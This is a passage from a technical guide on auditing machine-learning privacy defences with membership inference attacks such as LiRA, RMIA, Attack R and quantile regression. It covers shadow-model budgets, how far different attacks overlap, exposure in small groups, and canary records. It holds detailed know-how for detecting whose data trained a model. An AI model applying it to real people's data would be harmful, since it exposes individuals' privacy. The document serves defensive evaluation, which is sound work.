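Subtracting an average ignores how much the scores vary. A gap of 2 is strong evidence if the shadow models nearly agree on a record and weak evidence if they differ widely. LiRA allows for this variation:

1. Train shadow models on random halves of the data, so that each record is in the training data of about half of them.
2. For each record, take every shadow model's confidence p in the correct label and convert it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)).
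3. Fit one normal distribution (a bell curve) to the values from models trained with the record, and another to the values from models trained without it.
4. Calculate φ for the target model and divide the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve. The result is the likelihood ratio.
5. Guess "member" if the ratio is above a threshold.

The conversion in step 2 spreads out confidences that bunch up near 1. For example, confidences of 0.99 and 0.999 become φ values of 4.6 and 6.9. The converted values also follow a bell curve fairly closely, unlike the raw confidences. When p is very close to 1, a computer calculates 1 − p inaccurately, so Carlini and colleagues recommend adding up the confidences of the wrong labels instead.

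The table works through two invented pictures that get the same confidence from the target model.

| | Unusual picture | Typical picture |
|---|---|---|
| Mean φ in models trained with it | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Mean φ in models trained without it | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Standard deviation of both curves | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Target model's confidence | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Target model's φ | 5.293 | 5.293 |
| Likelihood ratio | 217 | 1.02 |

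The target's confidence is strong evidence that the unusual picture is a member, but almost no evidence about the typical one. A loss threshold would classify both pictures the same way.

An "offline" version of LiRA needs less computation. It uses only shadow models trained without the record and calculates how often they would produce a value as high as the target's, which is 0.05% of the time for the unusual picture and 38% for the typical one. This version suits an attacker who must judge new records without training more models. An evaluator knows all the records in advance and can run the full version on all of them with a single set of shadow models.

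The full version is also more dependable. Carlini and colleagues found that the offline version's TPR at 0.1% FPR was at most 20% lower than the full version's. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the same code and found a much larger difference, with a CIFAR-10 AUC of 0.552 for the offline version and 0.720 for the full version. They note that two earlier papers also failed to match the published offline results.

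Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most datasets and 64 for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. At six minutes per CIFAR-10 model, training 256 of them one after another takes about 26 hours. The benefit of adding more models tapers off beyond 64. With fewer than 64, the attack works better if all records share one estimate of the variance, because there are too few values to estimate it separately for each record.

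An evaluator who leaves out implementation steps can end up running a much weaker attack under the same name. On CIFAR-10, an attack that used only the two averages for each record had a TPR of 1.7% at 0.1% FPR. Converting the confidences and fitting bell curves raised this to 5.6%. Also querying a mirrored copy of each picture raised it to 7.5%, and using 18 flipped and shifted copies raised it to 8.4%.

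### Attack R and RMIA

Attack R, also from "Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models", uses a count instead of bell curves. It takes shadow models trained without the record and counts how many have a loss on the record at least as high as the target model's. If 998 out of 999 do, the target would be unlikely to have such a low loss without training on the record, so the attack guesses "member". With 999 shadow models, Attack R had more than ten times the TPR of Attack P at low FPRs on Purchase100, the set of shopping records.

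Because the attack relies on counting, the lowest FPR it can target with N shadow models is 1/N, so an FPR of 0.1% takes about 1,000 models. LiRA avoids this limit by assuming that the bell curve continues beyond the measured values.

The robust membership inference attack, or RMIA, which Zarifzadeh and colleagues proposed, also compares the record with other records. For the record x and another record z from the population, it calculates

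LR(x, z) = [p(x) / p̄(x)] / [p(z) / p̄(z)],

where p is the target model's confidence in the correct label and p̄ is the average confidence over the shadow models. The score of x is the share of population records z for which this ratio is at least γ, a setting of 1 or more.

Suppose the target model's confidence in a record is 0.9 and the shadow models average 0.6, so the ratio p / p̄ is 1.5. If this ratio is below 1.5 for 970 out of 1,000 population records, then with γ = 1 the record's score is about 0.97. Comparing the record with the population shows whether 1.5 is high for a non-member. Attack R does not make this comparison. About 2,500 population records were enough on CIFAR-10, and ten times as many raised the AUC by less than 0.01.

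RMIA's main advantage is that it needs few shadow models. With one shadow model, trained without the records under attack, its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.686, against 0.637 for Attack R and 0.532 for offline LiRA. With 254 models, RMIA and the full version of LiRA had almost the same AUC, at 0.723 and 0.720. RMIA's TPR at 0.01% FPR was 4.3% and LiRA's was 3.4%, but both figures varied by 0.5 to 1 percentage points across target models.

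Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues point to a different comparison, in which LiRA with enough shadow models identified many more exposed records than RMIA or Attack R at 0.1% FPR. The evidence therefore favours RMIA when there are few shadow models, but doesn't settle which attack is better when there are many. An evaluator with many shadow models can run both attacks on the same set.

### Quantile regression

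Some attacks set a separate threshold for each record without using shadow models. In *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023) train a single attack model on known non-members and the confidence scores that the target model gives them. For an FPR of α, the attack model predicts a threshold for each record that only a fraction α of similar non-members would exceed. The attack guesses "member" when the record's confidence score is at least that threshold.

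The attack model learns this level by minimising the pinball loss,

max{α(q − s), (1 − α)(s − q)}.

With α = 0.01, a prediction that is 1 too high adds 0.01 to the loss, while one that is 1 too low adds 0.99. Training therefore raises the prediction until about 99% of non-members' scores are below it.

Bertran and colleagues' attack beat LiRA at every FPR on an ImageNet model but did worse on CIFAR-10, where less data was available. It needs no knowledge of the target model's design. Zarifzadeh and colleagues argue that it takes more compute than it appears to, because the evaluator has to train several attack models to tune it and then another for each FPR.

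Quantile regression is particularly useful when training with a defence takes a lot of compute. The attack model is trained on the defended model's outputs, so the evaluator does not have to train shadow models with the defence. But the attack uses only confidence scores, so a defence that masks them can still defeat it.

### Attacks that read other signals

The loss trajectory attack, from *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (2022), uses the way a record's loss changes during training. An attacker cannot watch the target model's training, so they train a new model to imitate the target's outputs and save a copy after each pass through the data. The record's losses in these copies approximate how its loss changed while the target was trained. The attacker does the same with a shadow model, whose members are known, and uses the resulting losses to train a classifier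 that distinguishes members from non-members. The attack requires training one shadow model and two imitation models.

Perturbation attacks query slightly altered copies of a record. One such attack, Merlin, adds random noise and checks how often the loss rises, on the theory that training leaves members near a low point of the loss. It has performed poorly on image classifiers. Carlini and colleagues queried each CIFAR picture 100 times and still found a TPR of 0.0% at 0.1% FPR. The label-only attacks that shift or flip a picture also use altered copies, and they perform better.

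BlindMI is a set-based attack, which classifies many records together. Adding a non-member to a set of records moves the centre of the model's outputs for that set towards the outputs for known non-members, and BlindMI looks for this movement. It needs no shadow models. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, its best version was correct 78.0% of the time.

An attacker with the model's weights can also calculate gradients, which show how the model would change if it trained on the record. A small gradient suggests that the model has already learned the record. In Song and Mittal's comparison, a published white-box attack, which uses the weights, was more accurate than the best output-only attack by about six percentage points on Purchase100 but by less than one point on Texas100 and CIFAR-100. Watson and colleagues found that a calibrated gradient score did better than a calibrated loss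 score on CIFAR-10 (AUC of 0.787 against 0.731) but worse on ImageNet.

Defences such as MemGuard alter a model's confidence scores after it has computed them. If the weights are published, anyone who has them can skip that step and read the original scores.

### How the best attack changes with the setting

Chen and colleagues compared 14 versions of these attacks while changing one part of the training process at a time. The table shows the accuracy of seven of them on CIFAR-100 in audit mode. The first two columns of results are for a ResNet-18, and the last is for a larger ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned (trained further) on CIFAR-100.

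| Attack | Ordinary training | DP-SGD | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 74.15% | 52.01% | 59.93% |
| RMIA | 75.26% | 66.73% | 65.90% |
| Modified entropy | 81.97% | 70.34% | 58.20% |
| Quantile regression | 80.53% | 69.89% | 72.56% |
| Trained classifier (Shokri and colleagues) | 63.00% | 63.27% | 50.10% |
| Merlin | 56.51% | 57.05% | 56.56% |
| BlindMI (best version on ordinary training) | 77.95% | 67.49% | 50.74% |

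An evaluator who ran only LiRA would have concluded that DP-SGD had removed nearly all the leakage, even though modified entropy still inferred membership correctly 70% of the time. On the fine-tuned model, modified entropy lost its lead to quantile regression, which was more than six points ahead of every other attack.

The gap attack, which guesses "member" whenever the predicted label is right, shows that some of these attacks failed. The DP-SGD model labelled 95.7% of its training pictures and 67.7% of test pictures correctly, so the gap attack would score 64.0%, twelve percentage points more than LiRA. On the fine-tuned model it would score 59.3%, better than modified entropy, the trained classifier, Merlin and BlindMI, so their low scores are more a sign of weak attacks than of the model's privacy.

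LiRA was at a particular disadvantage in this benchmark because Chen and colleagues trained only five shadow models, on data that did not overlap with the target's. LiRA therefore had five models trained without each record and none trained with it, but it needs 64 or more models to work well. In Carlini and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, with 256 shadow models, LiRA had a TPR of 27.6% at 0.1% FPR, against 1.4% for modified entropy. In Chen and colleagues' tests with ordinary training, LiRA had 2.5% and modified entropy 8.9%. The two groups attacked different networks, but the reversal suggests that LiRA ranked low largely because it had so few shadow models.

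The DP-SGD results are also weak evidence about differential privacy. Chen and colleagues do not state ε, and their DP-SGD model was more accurate on test images than the undefended one, which suggests that they added little noise. They also give two different accuracies for LiRA on this model, 50.03% and 52.01%, and do not report how much results vary between runs, so differences of two or three percentage points are too small to rank the attacks.

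The order changes again at a low FPR. Quantile regression was one of the most accurate attacks under ordinary training, but its TPR at 0.1% FPR was only 0.24%, little better than guessing. Of the five attacks in the table for which Chen and colleagues report this measure, RMIA had the highest TPR, at 9.4%. Under DP-SGD, RMIA's TPR fell to 0.14%, while that of modified entropy was 3.0%. An evaluator cannot know in advance which of these patterns a new defence will produce, so the suite should not depend on one kind of evidence.

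### A rule for choosing

A reasonable minimum is four attacks, plus others where the budget allows:

1. **A strong attack calibrated for each record.** Use the full version of LiRA with at least 64 shadow models, or RMIA with fewer. With a large set, run both.
2. **A cheap threshold attack.** Modified entropy with separate thresholds for each class is a good default. It takes almost no effort, and it can succeed where a calibrated attack breaks down.
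3. **A label-only attack.** This catches defences that mask confidences, especially if the evaluator calibrates it for each record.
4. **An attack built for the defence.** It should target whatever the defence leaves unchanged or newly exposes.
5. **Further attacks that read a different signal.** Quantile regression and loss trajectory are good candidates, along with a gradient attack if the developer will publish the weights.

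A second attack of the same kind adds little. On Purchase100, Attack P and an attack that set its loss thresholds using shadow models mostly identified the same records as members, with similar confidence. A weaker attack that uses different evidence can be more valuable, because it may find members that the first attack misses.

Training the shadow models takes most of the compute, and many attacks can use the same models. The table lists what each attack requires, assuming a shared set of shadow models with each record in the training data of half of them.

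| Attack | Shadow models needed | Use of the shared set |
|---|---|---|
| Gap attack, Attack P | None | Not needed |
| Modified entropy, thresholds by class | 1 or more | Any of the models |
| Trained classifier | 1 or more | Any of the models |
| Difficulty calibration | 1 or more | Models trained without the record |
| RMIA | 1 or more | All, or only those trained without the record |
| LiRA | 64 or more | All of the models |
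| Attack R | About 1,000 for 0.1% FPR | Models trained without the record |
| Label-only, calibrated for each record | A large set, as for LiRA | All, if they label altered copies too |
| Loss trajectory | 1, plus two imitation runs | Any one of the models |
| Quantile regression | None, but several attack models | Not needed |
| Merlin | 1 or more, to set the threshold | Any of the models |
| BlindMI | None | Not needed |
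| Gradient attack | None, or 1 or more if calibrated | Models trained without the record |

With 256 shared models, only 128 are trained without any given record, so the evaluator cannot set a target FPR below about 0.8% for Attack R. The attack can still contribute a score to the suite, but the evaluator should not present it as a test at 0.1% FPR.

To let the attacks share the same models, the evaluator trains each model with the complete defence and keeps a list of its training records. The evaluator then runs each model on every record and its altered copies, and saves all the confidences that the defence releases. For 256 models, 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 18 versions of each picture and 10 labels, that is about 2.3 billion numbers, or roughly 9 gigabytes. Most of the attacks can use these saved confidences without further training. The attack built for the defence may need different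 queries, so it is best to design it before discarding the models.

If the defence takes too much compute to train more than once or twice, the suite has to use attacks that need few or no shadow models. RMIA still works with one or two, and quantile regression and Attack P need none. The suite then leaves out the strongest version of LiRA and any label-only attack calibrated for each record, and the evaluator should say so when reporting that the attacks failed.

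### What the toolkits contain

Evaluators have to write the attack tailored to the defence themselves, but they can use existing code for other attacks in the suite. The open-source ML Privacy Meter includes Attack P, Attack R, RMIA and an attack similar to Attack R that compares the target with models trained to imitate it. TensorFlow Privacy, Google's library, includes Song and Mittal's threshold attacks, and its repository contains the original LiRA code. Wang and colleagues released code that runs several families of attacks together, including LiRA, Attack R, loss trajectory and a label-only attack.

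A single run of this code is not equivalent to the published experiments. Zarifzadeh and colleagues averaged their main results over ten target models. Carlini and colleagues repeated each attack ten times on every dataset except ImageNet, and Watson and colleagues repeated most of theirs on five fresh splits of the data. With this or any other toolkit, such as LeakPro or SACRO-ML, the evaluator should check whether a "repeat" retrains the target model or only reruns the attack on the same model. The evaluator should also check whether the software uses the true membership labels to set its thresholds.

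The usual check on an undefended model matters here too, because even the original code may not reproduce the published result, as Zarifzadeh and colleagues found with offline LiRA.

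## Why an attack with low scores can still find members that others miss

The TPR measures the share of members an attack finds, but not which members they are. If two attacks each find ten out of 1,000 members, they may have found the same ten people or twenty different ones. If they found twenty, an evaluator who keeps only one of the attacks overlooks ten exposed people.

### Comparing seven attacks record by record

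Wang and colleagues ran seven attacks on the same models and compared the members each one flagged to see how often the attacks disagreed. They used the loss attack, Shokri and colleagues' trained classifier, a label-only attack that queries rotated pictures, difficulty calibration, LiRA, Attack R and the loss trajectory attack. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Purchase100, Texas100 and CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10 pictures with others from ImageNet. They took 60,000 records from each dataset, trained the target model on 15,000, kept 15,000 as non-members and gave the attacker the other 30,000 for training shadow models.

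The researchers built each attack six times with different random seeds. They set each instance's threshold to flag 10% of non-members, because a looser threshold would by itself find more members. They call the set of members flagged by at least one instance the attack's coverage, and the set flagged by all six its stability.

They compared these sets with the Jaccard index, which divides the size of their overlap by the size of their union. If two attacks each flag 100 members and share 50 of them, the union contains 150 members and the index is 50/150, or about 0.33.

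On CIFAR-10, the index for most pairs of attacks was below 0.4 for coverage and below 0.1 for stability. LiRA and Attack R, which used the same 20 shadow models, were more alike than most. Difficulty calibration, loss trajectory and Attack R, which all rely on the loss, were also more alike than most. The plain loss attack was not very similar to any of the others.

The overlap shrank as the FPR fell. At an FPR of 0.1%, half of the pairs had a stability index below 0.004, and the highest was 0.08. Wang and colleagues concluded that different attacks are most confident about nearly separate groups of members, so an attack with a lower score can still be worth running.

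The comparison is uneven because the loss attack involves no randomness. Its six instances are identical, so its coverage is the same as a single instance's. Each new instance of the other attacks increases both their coverage and the share of non-members they flag. Two sets of very different sizes cannot have a high Jaccard index, even if one contains the other.

### Why attacks might find different members

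Wang and colleagues looked for causes in two ways. First, they plotted the target model's raw outputs, compressed to two dimensions, for the members that only one attack found consistently. The members unique to the loss attack and those unique to the label-only attack formed visibly different clusters.

This plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because the loss attack flags any record with a very low loss, member or not. The records it flags will therefore cluster among the model's confident predictions even if the attack cannot tell members from non-members. Plotting the non-members that each attack flagged would have helped, because similar clusters there would mean that the pattern comes from the scoring rule, not memorisation.

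The second experiment changed only how many of the target model's outputs one attack used. The attack's trained classifier received the highest output, the three highest, or all ten. The three-output and ten-output versions overlapped more with each other in the members they found than either did with the one-output version. They also tended to find members for which the model's highest output was far above its second highest. This gap varied more among the members that the one-output version found.

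The attack method stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the choice of signal affects which members an attack flags. The three-output and ten-output versions were similar because the outputs below the top three are usually close to zero and add little information. We cannot tell from the experiment how many of the newly flagged members had left a real trace in the model.

### How much overlap chance would produce

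Low overlap does not by itself mean that attacks detect different people. Suppose one attack flags a share a of members, another flags a share b, and the two choose independently. The expected Jaccard index is approximately

ab / (a + b − ab).

If each attack flags 17% of members, this is 0.029 / 0.311, or about 0.09. The table gives the result for other shares.

| Share of members each attack flags | Jaccard index if they choose independently |
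|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.003 |
| 5% | 0.03 |
| 17% | 0.09 |
| 40% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.67 |

The Jaccard index falls as attacks flag a smaller share of records, and this alone explains some of the drop that Wang and colleagues saw at low FPRs. The sets also become so small that, at an FPR of 0.1%, most attacks found fewer than ten members consistently once enough instances had run. If two attacks each have ten such members and share one, the index is 1/19, or about 0.05, so a single record largely determines the result.

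A larger problem at an FPR of 10% is that an attack flags many members by chance, just as it flags a tenth of non-members, and not because training left a trace. Suppose there are 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and two attacks each detect 80 exposed members with certainty and flag a random 10% of everyone else. The table compares the case where both attacks detect the same 80 members with the case where each detects a different 80.

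| | Same 80 people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Members that each attack flags | 172 | 172 |
| Members that both flag | 89 | 24 |
| Members that only the first flags | 83 | 148 |
| Non-members that only the first flags | 90 | 90 |
| Jaccard index | 0.35 | 0.08 |

In the first case the attacks agree completely about who is exposed, yet their index is only 0.35. The index would probably be somewhat higher in practice, because both attacks query the same model and are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

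Taking the union of six instances makes this problem worse. If false positives were independent across instances, six instances with a 10% FPR each would together flag 47% of non-members. Wang and colleagues found that the FPR of their coverage sets rose with each added instance.

The stability sets contain fewer lucky hits, but they can make two attacks look more different than they are. Suppose two attacks can detect the same 100 people, but each instance finds each person only 70% of the time. An attack's stability set, the people all six instances find, will contain about 12 of the 100, since 0.7⁶ is 0.118. The two attacks' sets will have few people in common, and their expected stability index is about 0.06. An index below 0.1 is therefore possible even when two attacks can detect exactly the same people, if each instance misses some of them.

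### Telling real differences from lucky hits

An evaluator can check whether an attack's unique finds are real by counting the non-members that it alone flags. In the invented example, when both attacks detect the same people, the first attack alone flags 83 members and 90 non-members, so its unique finds are no better than guesses. When the attacks detect different people, it alone flags 148 members and 90 non-members, and the excess of members is evidence that it finds members that the other misses. If there are equal numbers of members and non-members, the evaluator can make this comparison using only the saved predictions.

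Wang and colleagues did not report precision for unique finds, but they did for each attack's stability set. It exceeded 95% for LiRA, difficulty calibration and loss trajectory, so lucky hits cannot explain much of the disagreement between those three. Requiring agreement between instances did not improve the trained classifier or the label-only attack in the same way. These two and the loss attack also overlapped less with other attacks than the stronger methods did with one another. At least some of their apparently unique finds may be false alarms.

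Combining the attacks at a fixed total FPR gives better evidence, because false alarms then count against the result. The fivefold gain on CIFAR-10 came from combining LiRA, Attack R, difficulty calibration and loss trajectory. Using all four did better than using any smaller set of them, even though loss trajectory alone had a TPR of only 0.2% at 0.1% FPR, the lowest of the four. This supports including an attack with a low score, but not the three weakest attacks, which Wang and colleagues left out because agreement between instances of these attacks did not improve precision.

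The most direct check is whether the same records reappear in new trials. The evaluator trains new target models, some with a given record and some without it, and runs both attacks on each model. If only the first attack can expose the record, it will flag the record more often in models trained with it than in models trained without it, while the second attack will flag it about equally often in both groups.

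Rerunning an attack on the same target model is not enough, because some attacks, such as the loss attack, flag the same records every time, including easy-to-predict ones that were never in the training data.

When records are exposed enough, some attacks agree almost completely. Wang and colleagues gave 300 training pictures the wrong labels, which a model can only fit by memorising the pictures. On these pictures, the coverage of LiRA and difficulty calibration had a Jaccard index of 0.97, because both attacks found nearly all of them. The trained classifier and the label-only attack did worse on these pictures than on ordinary ones, probably because their training data contained no such extreme cases. Some of the disagreement on ordinary pictures therefore probably concerns borderline cases, but an uncalibrated attack can also miss records that a calibrated one finds easily.

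### Whether one strong attack is enough

Jebreel and Sánchez used LiRA as their only attack, arguing that weaker attacks are likely to do no better. They cite a comparison in which, they say, LiRA detected nearly all the members that its competitors flagged at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

That comparison comes from *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024), a study of how to find exposed records with little computation. Pollock, Shilov and colleagues trained a classifier on 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and attacked it with LiRA, RMIA and Attack R. LiRA and RMIA used 256 shadow models, and Attack R used the 128 that had not been trained on the picture being tested. At 0.1% FPR, LiRA flagged 9.7% of members, RMIA 5.0% and Attack R 4.2%. LiRA flagged about 93% of the members that at least one attack flagged.

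The remaining 7% is about 180 people. RMIA flagged about 1,250 members and Attack R about 1,050, so together they flagged between 1,250 and 2,300, depending on how much they overlapped. LiRA therefore missed between 8% and 15% of the members the other two found, so "nearly all" is a slight overstatement. Lucky hits probably don't explain all of these misses, because an FPR of 0.1% would produce only about 25 per attack among 25,000 members. Pollock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who relies on LiRA alone could miss people at risk, since nobody can predict which attack an adversary will use.

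These results conflict less with those of Wang and colleagues than they seem to. Attack R flagged fewer than half as many members as LiRA. Even if LiRA had found all the members Attack R flagged, the Jaccard index between the two would have been at most 0.43, because the index counts the members only LiRA found as disagreement. An evaluator deciding whether to add an attack needs to know how many members it finds that the existing attacks miss, which the index does not measure.

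The number of shadow models explains part of the remaining difference. Wang and colleagues used 20 for LiRA and Attack R. Pollock and colleagues' results for smaller sets suggest how much the number matters.

| Attack | Shadow models | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 16 | 4.6% |
| LiRA | 64 | 6.6% |
| LiRA | 256 | 9.7% |
| RMIA | 16 | 4.5% |
| RMIA | 256 | 5.0% |
| Attack R | 32 | 0.0% |
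| Attack R | 128 | 4.2% |

With 16 shadow models, LiRA flagged about 1,150 members, at most 44% of the roughly 2,600 that the three full-sized attacks found together. Running LiRA with so few shadow models therefore leaves far more members for other attacks to find.

But the number of models cannot be the whole explanation. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' LiRA had a TPR of 0.5% at 0.1% FPR, about a ninth of what Pollock and colleagues achieved with 16 shadow models. One reason may be the target model, which classified 89% of its training images correctly on average, against more than 99% in Pollock and colleagues' study. Another may be how Wang and colleagues trained their shadow models. They say they used the full version of LiRA, but also that they trained the shadow models only on a pool that excluded the records under attack. If so, LiRA could not compare models trained with and without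 each record, as the full version requires.

The two studies also chose different attacks. LiRA, RMIA and Attack R all compare the model's confidence in the correct label with that of shadow models, so they are likely to find many of the same people. Pollock and colleagues did not test a label-only or loss trajectory attack, but they did run the plain loss attack. Only 5% of the 1,250 members it ranked highest were among those that the other three attacks flagged, compared with about 10% for a random choice. However, the loss attack's TPR at 0.1% FPR was 0.0%, so its unusual choices were mostly records that are easy for any model to classify, rather than people whom LiRA had missed.

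On an ordinary image classifier, closely related attacks find few members that LiRA with 256 well-trained shadow models misses. This doesn't extend to defended models such as those using HAMP, against which Aerni and colleagues' label-only attack achieved nearly three times LiRA's TPR. Jebreel and Sánchez acknowledge that they tested no attack other than LiRA, although they expect their conclusions to apply to similar ones. They also misreport the FPR for Wang and colleagues' figures on agreement between runs as 0.1%, when it was 0.1, or 10%.

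To settle the question, someone would have to run all the attack families on the same defended model with several hundred shadow models, at a low FPR, and count, for each attack, the non-members among the examples that it alone flags as members. Until then, an evaluator with a limited budget should first give LiRA enough shadow models, then add attacks that use different signals.

### Groups that an average hides

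An attack can also score badly overall because it works only on a small part of the data. Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, studied how exposure differs between groups, such as people of different races. They define vulnerability as

V = 2 × (attack accuracy) − 1,

with equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing gives 0 and a perfect attack gives 1. This is the same as the TPR minus the FPR. The best possible attack using a given signal, such as the loss, flags whichever values of that signal make this difference as large as possible. Its vulnerability is therefore the total variation distance between members and non-members, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two groups assign to any set of values.

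This explains why a model can leak membership without overfitting on average. Members and non-members may have the same average loss but differently shaped loss distributions, and an attacker can use that difference.

It also explains why a highly vulnerable group can barely change an overall score. If an attacker can use a separate rule for each group, the highest overall vulnerability is the average of the groups' vulnerabilities, weighted by size. A group that makes up 5% of the data and has a vulnerability of 0.8 adds only 0.04 to the total, which raises the attack's accuracy from 50% to 52%.

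Suppose a model has one common class and one rare class. In the common class, members and non-members have the same distribution of losses, with half of each group below 0.1. The rare class is harder, so even its members have losses above 0.1, but most members have losses below 1 and most non-members have losses above 1. The table compares an attack that uses a threshold of 0.1 for both classes with one that uses a threshold of 1 for the rare class.

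| | Common class | Rare class | Both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Non-members | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| One threshold: members flagged | 475 | 0 | 475 |
| One threshold: non-members flagged | 475 | 0 | 475 |
| One threshold: accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Separate thresholds: members flagged | 475 | 45 | 520 |
| Separate thresholds: non-members flagged | 475 | 5 | 480 |
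| Separate thresholds: accuracy | 50% | 90% | 52% |

The attack with one threshold detects nothing. With separate thresholds, its overall accuracy is still only 52%, but it correctly classifies nine in ten people in the rare class. An attacker could ignore the common class and flag only 50 people in the rare class, 45 of them members, for a precision of 90%.

Song and Mittal's thresholds differ by class, and Shokri and colleagues train one attack classifier per class. When there are too few shadow models to run LiRA well, rules like these can recover some of the advantage it gets from using a separate rule for each record. An attacker can also group records by demographics, if the records include that information or the attacker can learn it elsewhere.

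### Measuring exposure in small groups

Separate rules for small groups can also create false alarms. Kulynych and colleagues examined an attack that Chang and Shokri had used to compare groups. For each group in the target model's data, it picks the loss threshold that best separates members from non-members. When a group has only a few dozen records, some threshold will usually separate members from non-members fairly well by luck.

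Kulynych and colleagues tested for this bias with a "model" that did not depend on its training data, so its true vulnerability was zero for every group. The attack with optimal thresholds still gave a vulnerability estimate of about 4% for a group of 50 records. In a second test, with group sizes from 25 to 1,000, the bias was larger for smaller groups. Two other methods showed no such bias. One trained an attack classifier for each group on shadow models, and the other classified a record as a member if its loss was below the group's average training loss.

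Audit mode, which tunes an attack on the target model's true membership labels, is therefore a poor way to compare small groups. The evaluator should instead set each group's threshold using shadow models. To check that the procedure reports no leakage when there is none, the evaluator can run it on a model that ignores its training data. A group with 50 non-members is also too small to measure attack performance at 0.1% FPR, because one false positive gives an FPR of 2%. The evaluator would have to pool results from many trials.

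To tell real differences from noise, Kulynych and colleagues trained 200 models of each type on different random halves of the data. For each type, they used analysis of variance to test whether average vulnerability differed between groups, then compared pairs of groups, correcting for the number of comparisons. On the Adult census records, a small neural network had an overall vulnerability of only 0.4% (an attack accuracy of 50.2%), but the differences between racial groups were statistically significant. On a set of Texas hospital records, a larger network had a vulnerability of 6.6%, and almost every pair of groups differed.

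A significant difference can be small. In the experiments on synthetic data, the differences were at most a few percentage points, though they were larger when the smaller group had fewer training records. These experiments used simple attacks and measured average accuracy, so they may understate what a calibrated attack would find in a small group at a low FPR.

A defence can change which groups are exposed. Kulynych and colleagues tested a constraint that makes a model's predictions similarly distributed across groups. For logistic regression on the Texas records, vulnerability differed significantly between groups only with the constraint, and the largest group was among those affected. Overall vulnerability barely changed, from 1.4% to 1.2%, so an evaluator who looked only at the total would have missed the shift. Differential privacy left no detectable differences between groups in their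 tests, but it lowered accuracy on the synthetic data by 5 to 45 percentage points.

An evaluator should therefore report results by class, and by demographic group where the data allow it, both with and without the defence. But some exposed records belong to no labelled group. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found that the CIFAR-10 pictures an attack exposed at a 1% FPR lay mainly at the edges of their classes. They included a cat hidden behind a red net and a tiny bird in a blue sky. A breakdown by class would have averaged these pictures with hundreds of ordinary cats and birds.

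## Testing the most exposed records

Results broken down by class or group can still hide one exposed person among many safe ones, so an evaluator who wants to know how badly a defence can fail someone has to measure leakage for individual records. On a poster about their work, Aerni and colleagues compare two defences from the point of view of one person in the training data. The first leaks 2% of records on average and leaks this person's record 2% of the time. The second looks twice as private on average, because it leaks only 1% of records, but it leaks this person's record every time.

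### The "name and shame" defence

Aerni and colleagues take this to its extreme with a mechanism they call "name and shame". Its designer picks one record x̂ in advance, and its whole output for a training set D_in is

NS(D_in) = 1 if x̂ is in D_in, and 0 otherwise.

Nobody could use this as a model, but it makes a good test of an evaluation method. The output gives away x̂'s membership with certainty and reveals nothing about any other record. Yet in a standard evaluation on a dataset D, half of which are members, every attack satisfies

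TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|,

where |D| is the number of records.

The extra term comes from x̂ alone. On all other records the attack does no better than chance, so it flags members and non-members at the same rate. When x̂ is a member, flagging it adds one true positive among |D|/2 members, which raises the TPR by 2/|D|. x̂ is a member in half of all random splits, so the average gain is 1/|D|. With 50,000 records and an FPR of 0.1%, the evaluator would measure a TPR of at most 0.102%. With 100,000 records it would be at most 0.101%, even though x̂ is just as exposed.

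Measuring at a low FPR shows whether an attack can be confident about some members, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the result is still a share of all members and adding safe records lowers that share. Discussions of differential privacy often use similar mechanisms to show why δ must be far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

### One picture across 20,000 models

Ordinary models also expose some records far more than others. Aerni and colleagues analysed 20,000 undefended CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training pictures, so every picture was used to train exactly 10,000 models. They used 64 of the models as shadow models for LiRA and attacked the other 19,936. They then summarised the same attack scores in two ways.

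The first measure was the usual population-level one. Each model had a single threshold, set so that 0.1% of non-members scored above it. The true positive rate (TPR), the share of members above the threshold, averaged about 4%.

They calculated the second measure separately for each picture, using its scores across all the attacked models. They set a threshold that the picture's score exceeded on 0.1% of the models trained without it, then calculated the percentage of models trained with it on which the score exceeded that threshold. For the most exposed picture, this was 99.9%.

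People in the dataset want to know how reliably an attacker could detect their own record, and the second measure is closer to that. It also matches differential privacy, whose guarantee holds for each record separately. The most exposed pictures included people labelled "truck", a bird sitting on a car, a boat on land and an aeroplane without wings.

### The canary method

Measuring one record's TPR at 0.1% FPR takes thousands of models, because 1,000 models trained without the record produce only one false alarm on average. Few evaluators can train a defended model that many times. Aerni and colleagues instead pool the results for a few hundred canaries, which are records designed to be about as exposed as the most exposed real one:

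1. Set aside 500 of the 50,000 training pictures and replace them with canaries. Keep the other 49,500 in every model's training data.
2. Train 64 models with the complete defence, and include each canary at random in exactly half of them.
3. Attack one model, using the other 63 as shadow models. Repeat until every model has been the target once.
4. Pool the 64 × 500 = 32,000 scores. Set a threshold that lets through 0.1% of the 16,000 non-member scores, and report the share of the 16,000 member scores above it.

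The 16 false alarms allowed are enough to set the threshold, although all the scores come from only 64 models. Running the same procedure on 500 ordinary pictures gives a population-level figure for comparison.

Keeping 49,500 pictures fixed makes the models more realistic than in the usual design, which trains on half the data, lowering accuracy and probably increasing memorisation. But fixing the pictures also means that the attacker knows almost all of the training data. To check whether this inflated the results, Aerni and colleagues compared models that shared their other training pictures with models whose training pictures they redrew each time. Sharing them raised the TPR at 0.1% FPR only slightly. With all 49,500 included, the attack did no better than in the usual design.

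### What makes a good canary

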